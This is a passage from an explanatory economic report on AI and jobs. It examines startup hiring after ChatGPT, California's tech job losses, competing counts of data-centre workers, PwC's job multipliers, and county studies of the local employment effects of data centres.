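| Adjusting for remote, offshorable and technology jobs | 4.9% |

Excluding venture-backed startups is the most direct check, because they had the most to lose when investors pulled back. But this removes only about a tenth of the data, and higher rates could also have hurt the remaining startups. Some may have been counting on a first funding round that never came, or selling to companies that were cutting budgets.

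Other results are harder to explain by interest rates. Employment at more and less exposed startups followed similar paths before ChatGPT's release, although rates had already risen sharply by then. Exposed startups also raised more money more often, the opposite of what we would expect if the shortage of money had hit them harder. Employment also varied with the type of task, falling by about 14 per cent at fully exposed startups where AI could do the main tasks of a job and rising by about 19 per cent where it could only help with secondary tasks, though the second estimate is imprecise.

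The main reason for doubt is the timing. The gap opened in the first quarter after the release, from December 2022 to February 2023, which gave companies very little time to reorganise around a new tool. Layoffs also peaked in January 2023 among startups that use Carta, which manages share ownership records, according to its *State of Startup Compensation H2 2025*. A startup that had hired too many people in 2021 might have cut junior office staff first, and many of those jobs have high AI scores. But the gap kept widening until 2025, which a single round of layoffs would not explain. AI probably reduced employment at existing startups, but part of the estimated effect may come from earlier over-hiring.

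### Fewer people for each dollar raised

Gupta and colleagues compare startups with one another, so their estimate excludes anything that affected all startups equally. The overall slowdown in hiring has been much larger than the effect they measured. Startups on Carta hired 26,030 people in January 2026, 65 per cent fewer than in January 2022. They lost 20,378, for a net gain of 5,652, compared with more than 55,000 four years earlier. Carta may revise the latest figures because companies often record new employees late.

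Carta links the slowdown to ChatGPT, but net hiring peaked in January 2022, ten months before ChatGPT's release. Departures have also fallen in Carta's data, while Gupta and colleagues found that AI exposure raised departures and left hiring unchanged. The general fall in hiring must therefore have other causes, or come from an effect of AI that reached all startups at once.

Startup hiring has not recovered as funding has grown. *Startups Raised 70 Percent More Capital but Hired 23 Percent Less* (Walker, 2025), by Carta's head of insights, compares the second quarter of 2025 with the start of 2023. Together, those changes mean that startups hired about 55 per cent fewer people per dollar raised. Walker's reasons include AI, founders' memories of over-hiring in 2021, and investors' growing interest in revenue per employee. Funding has also become concentrated in fewer companies, which would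 reduce hiring even if each company hired as before.

The average startup team has shrunk at every funding stage shown below. Startups usually raise a small seed round first, then larger rounds called Series A, B and so on. The averages come from Carta, and Sierra Ventures' *Inception Investing in 2026 According to Data* reports the ones for the first two rounds.

| Round | Earlier average team | Recent average team |
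|---|---|---|
| Seed | 10.3 (2021) | 6.2 |
| Series A | 25.9 (peak) | 16.8 |
| Series B | 53 (2023) | 45 (2025) |
| Series D | about 185 (2023) | 131 (2025) |

For seed to Series B, Carta counts full-time employees who hold shares on the day the company raises money, as Walker explains in *Is AI Actually Taking Startup Jobs Data From 2019 to 2024* (2025). A startup that replaced two of these employees with two contractors would appear to have shrunk, although the same number of people worked there.

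Revelio Labs' *Startups Are Hiring Less and Raising More* (2025) uses online profiles and finds that the median US technology startup raising a Series A had 57 people in 2020 and 47 in 2025. Over the same period, the median round grew from $10 million to $15 million, so the number of employees per $1 million raised fell from about 5.7 to 3.1. Most of that change came from larger rounds. If teams had stayed at 57 people, the ratio would still have fallen to 3.8. Consumer prices also rose by about a quarter, so part of the extra money only covered higher costs.

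This ratio does not measure how many jobs the money created, because the 47 people already worked there when the round closed. Hiring after a round is more relevant, and Revelio Labs found that startups hired more slowly after their Series A in 2024 and 2025 than in 2020 to 2022.

At the top of the market, funding has almost no link to staff numbers. Safe Superintelligence, an AI lab co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had 10 employees when it raised $1 billion in September 2024, according to Reuters. That is $100 million per employee, about 300 times Revelio Labs' 2025 figure for Series A rounds. The company planned to spend the money on computing power as well as hiring.

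In 2026 more of the money has gone to later rounds. Walker and Neville (2026), in *Carta Data Minute*, report that seed funding on Carta fell from $6.5 billion in the first half of 2025 to $3.8 billion in the first half of 2026, while funding at Series C and later rose from $23.9 billion to $31.8 billion. Walker, in *Rising Valuations but Fewer Startup Rounds in 2026*, reports that startups are also completing fewer rounds. Gupta and colleagues found more and smaller first investments, but this may no longer describe the market, because their investment data end in 2024 and they only compare investors with one another. If the number of newly funded companies matters more for jobs than the amount invested, as older evidence from US cities suggests, this shift is bad for hiring.

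### Record funding and falling employment in California

Fox (2026) reports in *Is California a Harbinger of the AI Job Disruption?* that California companies received a record 85 per cent of US venture capital in the first quarter of 2026. But the state had lost 107,900 technology jobs, broadly defined, since August 2022, a fall of 11 per cent. In *Tech jobs keep moving out of California*, Fox (2024) had used the state's share of venture capital as a rough guide to where technology jobs would go next, but warned that the theory was "not airtight".

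A few companies account for most of California's record funding. Five deals made up 73 per cent of the quarter's US total (PitchBook, 2026). If all five companies are Californian, the state received about 44 per cent of the remaining money, close to its 47 per cent share of all US venture capital in 2023. Its share of the number of US deals was 31.5 per cent in 2025, compared with 32.5 per cent in 2015 (Axios, 2026). California has therefore not had an unusual boom in the number of companies funded, so there was little reason to expect an unusual rise in jobs.

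The two figures also cover different periods. The job losses began three months before ChatGPT's release and built up over more than three years, while the 85 per cent refers to money raised in a single quarter. The companies could not yet have spent most of that money, and much of it will go to data centres and chips, often outside the state.

The employment figures also include large established companies such as Google and Meta, which pay their staff out of revenue and don't need venture capital. Startups are too small to offset large cuts at such companies. Startups on Carta added only about 68,000 jobs nationwide in the ten quarters to mid-2025, according to Carta's *The missing startup jobs*. Even if all of those jobs had been in California, they would not have made up for the state's loss.

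Some of California's lost jobs may have moved to other states. Apricitas' *California Keeps Losing Tech Jobs* reports that US technology employment has fallen by about 90,000 from its 2023 peak, less than California's loss alone. The dates and perhaps the definitions differ, but the figures suggest that technology employment has held up better in the rest of the country.

The contrast shows that a state can attract record venture funding while employment falls in the industries that receive it. It doesn't show that AI investment caused the losses or failed to create jobs, because these figures can't establish whether California would have lost 90,000 technology jobs or 130,000 without the money.

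## How many people work in data centres?

AI companies spend much of the money they raise on computing, so a large part of it goes to data centres. Published counts of the people who work in US data centres run from about 23,000 to more than 1 million. The lowest is in *Artificial Jobs* (2026) by Food & Water Watch, a campaign group that wants a national moratorium on new data centres. The highest is in PwC's *Economic Contributions of Data Centers in the United States* (2026), which the industry's trade association, the Data Center Coalition, commissioned. The 2025 edition used a narrower definition and reached a much lower number.

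Government figures fall in between. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Employment in Data Centers Increased by More Than 60%* gives 501,000 for 2023, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics' monthly payroll tables (2026) give 454,800 for October 2026.

| Source | Year | Count | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food & Water Watch | 2024 | 23,000 | Permanent data-centre staff, scaled up from Virginia |
| Bureau of Labor Statistics | October 2026 | 454,800 | Employees in industry code NAICS 518 |
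| U.S. Census Bureau | 2023 | 501,000 | Apparently the same code |
| PwC, 2025 report | 2023 | 603,900 | The same code, plus self-employed people |
| PwC, 2026 report | 2024 | 1,005,080 | The same code, plus parts of other IT industries |

### What NAICS 518 contains

US statistics have no industry code for data centres alone. The closest is code 518 in the North American Industry Classification System (NAICS), which covers computing infrastructure providers, data processing, web hosting and related services. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) publishes monthly employment figures for this code, and news reports often treat them as a count of data-centre workers.

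The code covers firms that host websites, store and process data, provide technical support, or digitise paper documents. Food & Water Watch looked through the Virginia companies that share the code and found a data-labelling service, a digital-identity company and several cybersecurity firms. Most of these companies' staff could do their jobs in an ordinary office.

Data centres seem to make up a small part of the code, judging by the number of workplaces. The code contained 55,939 private workplaces in early 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Data Processing, Hosting, and Related Services*, while Hicks cites counts of between 4,200 and 5,400 data centres nationwide. At least nine in ten of the workplaces must therefore be something other than data centres. The average workplace in the code had about nine employees.

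The jobs counted as data-centre employment are also often not where the data centres are. San Francisco, Los Angeles and Santa Clara counties have 60 per cent of California's "data center" employment, according to the U.S. Census Bureau. San Francisco is small, expensive and crowded, so it is better suited to the offices of hosting companies than to warehouses full of servers. Virginia has about 33 per cent of US data-centre capacity but only 4 per cent of the jobs in the industry code, by Food & Water Watch's calculation.

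The code also misses some people who do work in data centres. The Bureau of Labor Statistics classifies each workplace by its main activity, so technicians who look after a server room in a bank's head office count as bank employees. A guard at a data centre who works for a security contractor counts under security services. The code probably misses far fewer people than the number of office workers it includes.

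Changes in the code's employment over time are hard to interpret for the same reasons. Employment rose from 306,000 in 2016 to 501,000 in 2023, but some of the increase may come from relabelling. Hicks notes that since 2010 the code has gained 256,000 jobs while telecommunications, a neighbouring code, has lost 294,000. He suspects that many of the same people, at the same companies, now do work that falls under a different code.

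More recently the series has fallen, from 480,700 in October 2025 to 466,100 in May 2026 (as the Bureau first published it) and 454,800 in October 2026. That is a drop of 5.4 per cent in a year of heavy spending on data centres. It doesn't show that data centres cut staff. If they had hired 10,000 technicians while hosting and data-processing firms cut 36,000 office jobs, the series would have fallen by about the same amount.

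### Scaling up from Virginia

Food & Water Watch tried to count only the people who run data centres. It started with Virginia, which has about a third of US data-centre capacity, more than any other state. Using state records and federal employment data, it estimated that data centres there employed about 7,600 people in 2024. They could draw 5,050 megawatts of electricity, so they had about 1.5 jobs per megawatt. If staffing per megawatt were the same nationwide, US data centres would employ about 23,000 people (7,600 ÷ 0.33).

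The starting figure of 7,600 is uncertain. Adding up the jobs that companies announced to Virginia's economic development agency gives 5,400. Another method divides the state's job growth in NAICS 518 by the capacity that Dominion Energy, Virginia's largest electricity company, connected in 2023 and 2024. The result is 2,148 jobs for 1,910 megawatts, or 1.12 jobs per megawatt, which implies 5,679 jobs in all. The Northern Virginia Technology Council, an industry group, puts the figure at 12,140 for 2023. Scaled up in the same way, the council's number gives about 37,000 jobs nationally, less than a tenth of the official count for the code. PwC's estimate for Virginia in 2023 is 47,870, about four times the council's.

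The scaling also assumes that data centres elsewhere need as many people per megawatt as Virginia's, but staffing varies greatly with the kind of operator. Cloud companies such as Amazon and Google run hyperscale data centres for their own use, while colocation operators rent space to other businesses. Revelio Labs' *Not All Data Centers Are Created Equal* (2026) found that colocation operators employ more than ten times as many people per square foot as hyperscale companies. They need salespeople, customer support and technicians on site, whereas almost 60 per cent of hyperscale companies' staff are engineers, many of whom can work somewhere else.

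If the rest of the country has more colocation than Virginia, 23,000 is too low. If Virginia's data centres have as many staff as the industry council thinks, and those in other states have twice as many per megawatt, the national total would be about 61,000. The number of people employed to run data centres is therefore probably in the tens of thousands.

Revelio Labs estimates that the more than 700 data centres now under construction could bring between 700,000 and 2.5 million on-site jobs, or roughly 1,000 to 3,500 each. That is very hard to believe, because even if everyone in NAICS 518 worked in one of the country's 4,200 or more existing data centres, the average would be no more than 108 people per centre. The estimate may be so high because it spreads each operator's entire workforce, including engineers at headquarters, over the floor space of its data centres.

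### How 603,900 jobs became 1 million

In its 2025 report, PwC treated NAICS 518 as the data-centre industry, while acknowledging that the code covers more than physical data centres. It put direct employment at 603,900 in 2023, about 100,000 more than the Census Bureau's figure. Much of the difference is probably due to self-employed people, whom PwC included and payroll data mostly leave out.

A year later, PwC put direct employment in 2023 at 1,004,780. The increase of 400,880 came from including existing jobs that PwC had previously counted in other industries. PwC argues that many IT firms outside NAICS 518 now do the same work as firms inside it, such as keeping a client's servers running, and that a count should include this work wherever it happens.

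To create a separate "data center industry", PwC identified the products that count as data-centre services, including computing, storage and hosting. It then used the Economic Census, the government's periodic survey of businesses, to find which industries sell them, and moved a matching share of those industries' output, jobs and pay into the new industry. As a simplified example, if an IT services industry has 1,000 workers and earns 30 per cent of its revenue from running clients' servers, 300 of its workers are counted as data-centre workers.

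This is a reasonable way to measure how many people provide computing services, but it makes the count an even worse measure of how many people work in data centres. The results also overlap with other official figures, so anyone who adds PwC's 1 million to employment in IT services counts the 300 workers in the example twice.

With the wider definition applied to both years, direct employment rose by 300 jobs, or 0.03 per cent, between 2023 and 2024. Direct pay, including benefits, rose by 11 per cent, so the industry spent more on roughly the same number of people. Comparing the 2023 figure in the first report with the 2024 figure in the second gives a misleading 66 per cent rise in employment, because the second report uses the wider definition.

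Over the same year, the jobs that PwC attributes to the industry's capital spending rose by 56 per cent, from 1,100,110 to 1,711,120. The two figures can move so differently because the first is the number of people working in a group of industries, while the second comes from a model whose main input is dollars spent.

### From dollars to supported jobs

The model is an input-output model, the most common tool for this kind of study. It starts with an amount of spending, uses a table of who buys from whom to follow the money from one industry to the next, and converts each industry's extra sales into jobs.

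Suppose a company pays builders $100 million for a data-centre building. According to the table, builders spend 40 cents of every dollar they receive on materials and services, and their suppliers spend 20 cents of every dollar on suppliers of their own. Suppliers therefore receive $40 million in the first round, $8 million in the second, $1.6 million in the third, and so on, for a total of $40 million ÷ (1 − 0.2), or $50 million. Workers at the builders and suppliers also spend their wages, which brings shops, restaurants and clinics another $30 million over all rounds of that spending.

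| Who receives the money | Sales | Jobs per $1 million | Jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builders | $100 million | 5 | 500 |
| Suppliers | $50 million | 4 | 200 |
| Shops and other services | $30 million | 10 | 300 |

*An invented example.*

The multiplier is the total number of jobs divided by the number at the start. Counting only builders and suppliers gives a Type I multiplier of 700 ÷ 500, or 1.4. Including the jobs that depend on workers' spending gives a Type II multiplier of 1,000 ÷ 500, or 2.

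A full model does the same sum for hundreds of industries at once. Write *f* for the list of initial purchases, *A* for the table of what each industry buys per dollar of its sales, and *x* for total sales. Total sales are the initial purchases plus everything that industries buy from one another to meet them:

*x* = *f* + *Ax*, so *x* = (*I* − *A*)⁻¹*f*

Here *I* is the matrix equivalent of the number 1, and the second equation is the equivalent of dividing by 1 − 0.2.

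PwC ran a model of this kind, from the firm IMPLAN, on both the industry's running costs and its capital spending. The government had not published capital spending by industry for 2023 or 2024, so PwC took a research firm's estimates of what the largest cloud companies spent worldwide and assigned a share to the United States. It then divided the money among buildings, servers and other assets. Because the model is proportional, an error in the spending figure produces the same percentage error in the job estimate. If the US share were a tenth too high, the estimate of 1.7 million capital-spending jobs would be about 156,000 too high.

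| Jobs | 2023, first report | 2023, second report | 2024, second report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 603,900 | 1,004,780 | 1,005,080 |
| Indirect and induced, from running costs | 3,454,600 | 2,609,390 | 2,778,900 |
| Indirect and induced, from capital spending | 619,760 | 1,100,110 | 1,711,120 |
| Total | 4,678,260 | 4,714,280 | 5,495,100 |
| Total per direct job | 7.7 | 4.7 | 5.5 |

*From PwC's 2025 and 2026 reports.*

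The reports give nearly the same total for 2023, although each of its parts changed by at least 400,000. PwC widened the definition, used a different source for capital spending and ran a newer version of the model. Some people previously counted as suppliers are presumably now counted as direct workers, which would raise the first row and lower the second. The totals may be close partly by luck.

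The multiplier fell from 7.7 to 4.7 between the two reports without any change in the economy it describes, so a town council should not apply it to a proposed data centre. A project with 100 permanent staff would appear to support 770 jobs in total using the first figure and 470 using the second. Both ratios also count jobs from one year's construction and equipment purchases, but divide by only the number of people in day-to-day operations. Excluding capital spending lowers the 2024 multiplier from 5.5 to 3.8.

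Few of the supported jobs involve building or equipping data centres. Construction accounts for 3.7 per cent of the indirect and induced jobs in 2024, or about 166,000, and manufacturing for 4.5 per cent. More than half are in services, including suppliers' professional and office work and jobs in the restaurants and clinics where workers spend their pay.

### Supported jobs are not additional jobs

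PwC says its results describe activity the industry supports, "not activity newly created or guaranteed in future periods". It also says the model's main simplifications are that firms always buy the same mix of inputs, prices never change, and no supplier runs short of workers or materials.

The last of these matters most for jobs. Hicks objects that input-output models estimate gross effects, because they in effect assume labour supply is perfectly elastic, meaning employers can hire as many people as they like without raising wages or taking anyone from another employer. In the invented example, all 500 builders would have to come from outside the workforce. If 400 of them left other building sites that then went short of staff, the model's estimate would still be 500 jobs, with nothing subtracted for the other sites or for whatever else the company could have done with $100 million.

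The same job can also be counted as supported by several industries. A waiter who serves a data-centre technician, a nurse and a car worker can appear in the totals for data centres, hospitals and car factories. If studies of every industry each found a multiplier of only 2, their totals would add up to twice as many jobs as the country has.

The industry still has a good case for counting jobs beyond its own payroll. Data centres buy a lot of equipment and outside services relative to the number of people they employ, so a direct count leaves out most of the labour that goes into them. PwC also notes that its method counts jobs supported through suppliers and household spending, but not jobs at the businesses that data-centre services make possible. Those businesses could add many jobs, or cut them if they use the computing to automate work.

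The 5.5 million figure is therefore a rough estimate of how many workers the spending reaches, under a broad definition of the industry. The number who would be out of work without data centres must be much smaller.

### Investment per permanent job

Critics of data centres often divide the money invested by the number of permanent jobs. The campaign group Food & Water Watch did this with Virginia's records of company announcements, and then with the industry council's figures for investment and jobs (last row below).

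| Money counted | Jobs counted | Investment per job |
|---|---|---|
| Announced for Virginia data centres since 1990 | Permanent jobs at the data centres | $13 million |
| Announced from 2020 to late 2025 | Permanent jobs at the data centres | $54 million |
| Announced from 1998 to 2025 | The same, plus secondary jobs elsewhere | $7.8 million |
| Council's estimate of the cost of building Virginia's data centres up to 2023, $203 billion | Council's estimate of employment, 12,140 | $16.7 million |

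The industry's figures give a higher cost per job than the critics' long-run figure of $13 million. The council counts more than twice as many workers as the announcements do, but its investment total is also much larger, at $203 billion. At $13 million each, the 5,400 announced jobs correspond to only about $70 billion. The cost per job varies widely when the sources are mixed. Dividing the council's $203 billion by Food & Water Watch's 7,600 workers gives about $27 million, while dividing $70 billion by the council's 12,140 workers gives about $6 million.

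Every version is far above the figure for other industries, where announced projects cost $137,000 per permanent job since 1990 and $322,000 since 2020, according to the same records. A very large new data-centre project can cost even more per job. Anthropic announced $50 billion of data-centre investment with 800 permanent jobs, or $62.5 million each.

These ratios divide a running total of investment by a headcount, so they can rise while staffing stays the same. Suppose a data centre costs $1 billion and has 100 staff, or $10 million per job. If the owner later replaces $600 million of worn-out servers and the total includes the new ones, the ratio becomes $16 million per job with the same 100 staff. The announcements also record what companies promised, so Food & Water Watch has to assume that every announced data centre is still open with the staff its owner planned.

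Investment per permanent job is a poor measure of the cost to the public, because most of the money is the company's own. A county or state that offers tax breaks would learn more by dividing the tax it gives up by the number of jobs it would not otherwise have had. Neither investment per permanent job nor the supported-jobs total shows how many jobs that is, and the first also leaves out the people who build the data centre.

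## How many jobs does a new data centre add where it is built?

Several teams of economists have estimated the net number of jobs a data centre adds to its county, with results ranging from roughly zero to more than 4,000. Industry groups usually publish the number of supported jobs instead. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *One Mid-Sized Data Center Can Generate Nearly $700 Million in Economic Output* (2026) estimates that one mid-sized centre supports 5,200 jobs.

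### Data centres go to counties that are already growing

Data centre operators first rule out places that don't meet a few basic requirements, such as enough electricity and a fibre-optic connection, and then compare costs and tax breaks, according to *Data Centers and Local Labor Markets* (Bahar and Wright, 2026). Counties that meet these requirements were growing faster than others before any data centre arrived. A simple comparison of counties with and without data centres would therefore overstate the effect on jobs, by a factor of three according to Bahar and Wright's estimate in an excerpt for the trade magazine Site Selection.

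Suppose a county with 100,000 jobs has been growing by 3 per cent a year, while most counties grow by 1 per cent. A data centre opens and adds 200 jobs in its first year, so the county gains 3,200 jobs instead of 3,000. An average county of the same size gains 1,000. Simply comparing the two gains would overstate the data centre's effect as 2,200 jobs. Difference-in-differences gives the same figure, because it assumes that both counties would have grown equally without the data centre.

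### Comparing counties with similar histories

Hicks applied difference-in-differences to Texas's 254 counties, using quarterly employment from 2000 to 2024 and the state's register of data centres that receive tax breaks. Each new centre was associated with about 153 extra jobs in NAICS 518, the industry code that includes data centres, and a tiny loss of jobs in the wider information sector. Neither estimate was statistically distinguishable from zero. Hicks concludes that the new jobs are real but that other information employers in the county lose about as many, partly because some existing workers are now counted under a different code.

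Hicks treats the net effect as zero, but the evidence does not establish that. The estimate of 153 jobs is imprecise enough to be consistent with no effect or with a few hundred jobs, and a hundred added technicians are very hard to detect in a county as large as Dallas. Hicks could not use the method for total employment, because the host counties were already on a different path before their data centres opened. An event study, which follows employment quarter by quarter around each opening, also showed no net gain, but it covered only the first two years.

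Hicks, Boyce and colleagues (2026), in *Data Centers and Local Labor Markets*, which has the same title as Bahar and Wright's paper, reach much the same conclusion with additional methods. They found negligible lasting gains in Texas. Neither large nor small data centres attracted clusters of technology employers, probably because computers that train AI models don't need to be near anyone in particular.

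National studies have found larger gains. Yue and Zeng (2026), in *Data centers boost jobs 4% in cities*, tracked counties before and after their first data centre opened and compared them with similar counties that had none. Employment was about 0.9 per cent higher in the first three years and about 3.5 per cent higher in the longer term. Wages rose by 5 per cent and the number of workplaces by 4.7 per cent.

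Employment rose by about 4.1 per cent in metropolitan counties, and the effect in less populous ones was negligible. Yue and Zeng argue that more of the money stays in a city because it already has contractors, equipment suppliers and skilled workers, many of whom a rural county has to bring in. The pattern would look similar, though, if some of the measured effect were city growth that would have happened anyway. Alvarez, Argente and colleagues (2026), in *Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI*, raise this objection to Yue and Zeng's method, noting that developers choose places where they expect growth.

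In the first version of their paper, in May 2026, Bahar and Wright tried to deal with the problem by using synthetic control, which builds an artificial comparison county from a weighted mix of real ones. Suppose a host county grew from 50,000 to 56,000 jobs before its data centre opened. No other county matched that growth, but county A grew from 50,000 to 54,000 and county B from 50,000 to 59,000. A mix of 60 per cent A and 40 per cent B grew to 56,000. If the host county later reaches 62,000 jobs and the mix reaches 60,000, the estimated effect is 2,000 jobs.

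They dated about 770 data centres, mostly from the edit histories of OpenStreetMap, a public map that volunteers update. They studied 93 counties that got their first large data centre between 2008 and 2024. Six years after the opening, total private employment was 4 to 5 per cent higher than in the synthetic counties. In the median host county, that meant about 4,400 more jobs, including 700 in construction and 500 in the information sector. Wages were about 3 per cent higher.

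The gain did not seem to come at the expense of adjoining counties. Employment there rose slightly, and employment across whole commuting zones, the areas within which people travel to work, rose by 1.7 per cent. If a zone has about two and a half times as many jobs as the host county, that is roughly as many jobs as a 4 to 5 per cent rise in the county.

Still, 4,400 jobs is a surprisingly large gain from a building that, according to Bahar and Wright, typically employs 50 to 200 people. About half of the host counties later attracted more data centres, which explains part of the gain. Matching counties on past growth also can't account for what developers know about a county's prospects. Bahar and Wright called the information-sector result the least settled of their findings, for much the same reason.

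### Counties whose data centre never came

They have since revised the study, and the results changed a great deal. *New evidence on data center employment effects*, their summary published by the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, uses about 1,500 data centres. Its new comparison group is the places where developers announced and then cancelled 52 projects.

A county with a cancelled project is a better comparison for the host county than a synthetic county is, because a developer chose it too. It presumably had the power lines, land and fibre that a data centre needs, and whatever growth prospects the developer saw. A synthetic county can match the host's past employment without having any of these.

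| | May 2026 version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres | About 770 | About 1,500 |
| Comparison | Weighted mix of counties with no large data centre | Places with cancelled projects |
| Total private employment | +4 to 5% | Not reported |
| Most closely related industries | Information +22% | Data processing +56%, telecommunications +43% |
| Jobs in a typical host county | About 4,400, of which 500 in information | About 100 to 200 |
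| Wages | +3% | No change |

The new figure of 100 to 200 jobs seems to cover only the industries in the revised estimates, so it is fairer to compare it with the earlier 500 information jobs than with the earlier 4,400. The drop is still large. The 56 per cent rise starts from a small base. If all of the 100 to 200 jobs were in data processing, a typical county had only about 180 to 360 such jobs to begin with.

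Cancelled projects are not a perfect comparison either. There are only 52 of them, and developers may cancel for reasons that also affect employment, such as a utility that can't supply enough power. Cancellations caused by residents' opposition are probably less of a problem, since opposition is a poor predictor of whether local employers are about to hire. Carbon Direct's *Community Opposition to AI Data Centers* (2026) reports that US cancellations quadrupled in 2025, mostly because of such opposition, so future studies should have a larger comparison group. But places with low unemployment may be more willing to reject a project, and they would have grown differently from places that accept one even without a data centre.

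### Who runs the data centre

Both versions of Bahar and Wright's study distinguish hyperscale from colocation centres. In the May version, information employment rose by 43 per cent in counties with only hyperscale centres but did not rise in colocation counties. In the revised version, data-processing jobs grew around both types, but telecommunications jobs grew only around hyperscale centres. Bahar and Wright think this is because a hyperscale campus needs high-capacity fibre connections and centres to manage its network, whereas a colocation centre's tenants may have no staff nearby.

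The breakdown by industry has changed too much to rely on. A follow-up note by Bahar and Wright (2026), *What Industries Cluster Around Hyperscale Data Centers?*, found that telecommunications employment rose by similar amounts around both types of data centre, 46 and 36 per cent. Most of the difference between the two types came from "other information services", a category that included web search and internet publishing. In data up to 2016, the category grew by 123 per cent in hyperscale counties and shrank by 61 per cent in colocation counties. From 2017, it shrank by 61 per cent in hyperscale counties and grew by 152 per cent in colocation counties, though this later window contains only 15 counties. The government also moved internet publishers to a different industry code during the period.

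Colocation centres may employ more people on site than hyperscale centres, since Revelio Labs found that they employ more per square foot. In the same note by Bahar and Wright, data-processing employment rose by 95 per cent in colocation counties and by 68 per cent in hyperscale ones. Counties that want on-site jobs might therefore prefer different operators from counties that want suppliers to move in.

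### Using data-centre growth abroad

Alvarez and colleagues built instruments by combining two facts about each county, both from before the boom, with the industry's growth in other countries. These are called shift-share instruments because they multiply a worldwide change (the shift) by each place's exposure to it (the share).

One instrument multiplies a county's closeness to a junction in the long-distance fibre network by the growth of data-centre revenue in China. The other multiplies the county's share of the country's urban college-educated population in 1980 by the growth of data-centre revenue outside the United States. The idea is that data centres abroad grow because demand for computing is growing everywhere, not because of local conditions in US counties. When demand surges, US counties near fibre should get more of the new buildings. If those counties also gain more jobs,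 the data centres are the likely reason.

They measured changes from 1995 to 2005, 2010, 2015 and 2020. The estimates below show the rise in each outcome when a county's cumulative data-centre revenue is multiplied by about 2.7, which is one unit on their logarithmic scale.

| Outcome | 1995–2005 | 1995–2020 | 1995–2020, within states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total employment | 0.022 | 0.039 | 0.026 (not significant) |
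| Data-processing employment | 0.092 (not significant) | 0.294 | 0.246 |
| Construction employment | 0.600 | 0.071 | 0.003 (not significant) |
| Number of workplaces | 0.026 | 0.062 | 0.063 |

An estimate of 0.039 means about 3.9 per cent more employment. The last column compares counties only with others in the same state, which removes the influence of anything that affects the whole state, such as its taxes or its growth as a technology centre. In that comparison, the estimated effect on total employment is a third smaller, and its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from roughly −0.5 to +5.7 per cent.

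The main weakness is the use of the 1980 college population as an instrument. Counties with many graduates in 1980 have attracted software firms, hospitals, universities and banks ever since, and would probably have done so without data centres. The estimates also rely mostly on this instrument. Its link with data-centre growth up to 2020 is about 40 times its standard error, compared with about 8 for fibre. When Alvarez and colleagues replaced revenue with a yes-or-no measure of whether a county ever had a data centre, they estimated that having one raised employment by about 19 per cent. They include that version only as a diagnostic, but it implies 19,000 extra jobs in a county with 100,000, which is hard to attribute to data centres.

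A later version of the paper drops the college measure. Alvarez and colleagues now base their instrument on where terrain made long-distance cable routes cheap to build and where buildings can connect to the cable. They multiply both by the growth of large facilities abroad. The new instrument does not systematically predict how counties were doing before the data-centre boom, which is a good sign for its validity. They still find that data centres raise total employment, and that construction gains are larger in the early years.

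Instruments of this kind are hard to get right. Bahar and Wright built one from the number of electrical substations in each county, but it also predicted growth in industries that data centres should not affect, so they used it only to check whether the effect was positive.

### Jobs per megawatt

Most of these studies treat small and enormous data centres alike, or measure size by revenue, which a county official is unlikely to know. Researchers at the MIT Center for Real Estate measured the jobs added per megawatt of capacity. Corbett (2026) reports in *This New Study Shows If Data Centers Are Actually Creating New Jobs* that they studied 1,584 US data centres that opened between 2000 and 2023. Local employment rose slightly in the first couple of years and faster after three to five, reaching a gain of about 2.74 jobs per megawatt. At that rate, a 300-megawatt data centre would add about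 820 jobs.

The job gains were mainly in transport and warehousing and in professional and technical services. Shops and restaurants saw little effect, which is surprising if workers' spending creates many of the local jobs. Warehouses, like data centres, need large, cheap sites with good roads and power, so part of the increase may come from the two being built in the same places.

The ratio is not a reliable guide to employment at the largest new projects. Microsoft's planned site in Pecos, a small town in west Texas, would have 2 gigawatts of capacity. At 2.74 jobs per megawatt, that would mean almost 5,500 jobs, but the company expects hundreds of long-term operational roles there, according to Skinner (2026), in *How many jobs do data centers create?* Yue and Zeng's results suggest that a remote county would gain few other jobs.

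### Why the estimates differ

| Study | Estimate | In a county with 100,000 jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Hicks | No detectable net gain | About 0 |
| Brookings, revised | 100 to 200 jobs in a typical host county | 100 to 200 |
| MIT, reported by Corbett | 2.74 jobs per megawatt | 820, for 300 megawatts |
| Yue and Zeng | +3.5% | 3,500 |
| Alvarez and colleagues, May version | +3.9% when revenue rises 2.7-fold | 3,900 |
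| Bahar and Wright, May version | +4 to 5% | 4,000 to 5,000 |

*The last column is illustrative.*

The studies differ in what they measure and which places they cover. Hicks counts each new data centre separately and looks mainly at a few industries. Yue and Zeng measure from a county's first data centre, so their long-term figure includes the effect of any that followed. Bahar and Wright's May version left out established hubs such as Northern Virginia, while Alvarez and colleagues cover almost every US county over 25 years.

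Bahar and Wright cite research by the economist Enrico Moretti and a co-author which found that one additional high-technology job in a city supports about 2.5 jobs in local services. At that rate, a data centre with 200 staff adds roughly 700 jobs, including its own, and one with 50 staff adds roughly 175. To reach Yue and Zeng's estimate of 3,500, a county with 100,000 jobs would need five data centres with 200 staff each. A metropolitan county that becomes a hub could have that many, but a single data centre in a small town could not add 3,500 jobs.

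The estimates also tend to shrink as the comparison improves, as Bahar and Wright's did when they switched to using cancelled projects as the comparison. A single data centre therefore probably adds between a few dozen and several hundred lasting jobs to its county, with more in cities. Estimates in the thousands most likely include later data centres, growth that would have happened anyway, or both.

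### Construction jobs

Building a data centre takes far more people than running it. Skinner reports that Meta expects more than 4,000 workers at the peak of construction on its $10 billion project in El Paso, Texas, and more than 300 permanent employees afterwards. Amazon has announced 2,250 construction jobs and 750 full-time positions for its data centres in north-west Louisiana.

These figures are hard to compare until they are converted to job-years, because the construction figures are peaks rather than averages. If the number of builders in El Paso averages half its peak over three years, construction provides 6,000 job-years. If 300 people then run the site for twenty years, operation also provides 6,000. The permanent staff would then do half of the total work, although they look like a small fraction of it in the announcement.

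Construction can be a steady source of work where developers keep starting new projects. Virginia's legislative research agency estimated in 2024 that the data centre industry supports about 74,000 jobs a year in the state, according to George Mason University's *Data Centers in Virginia* (2026). About 59,000 of them, roughly four-fifths, are temporary construction jobs that last only as long as companies keep building at the same pace. A typical finished data centre employs about 50 people.

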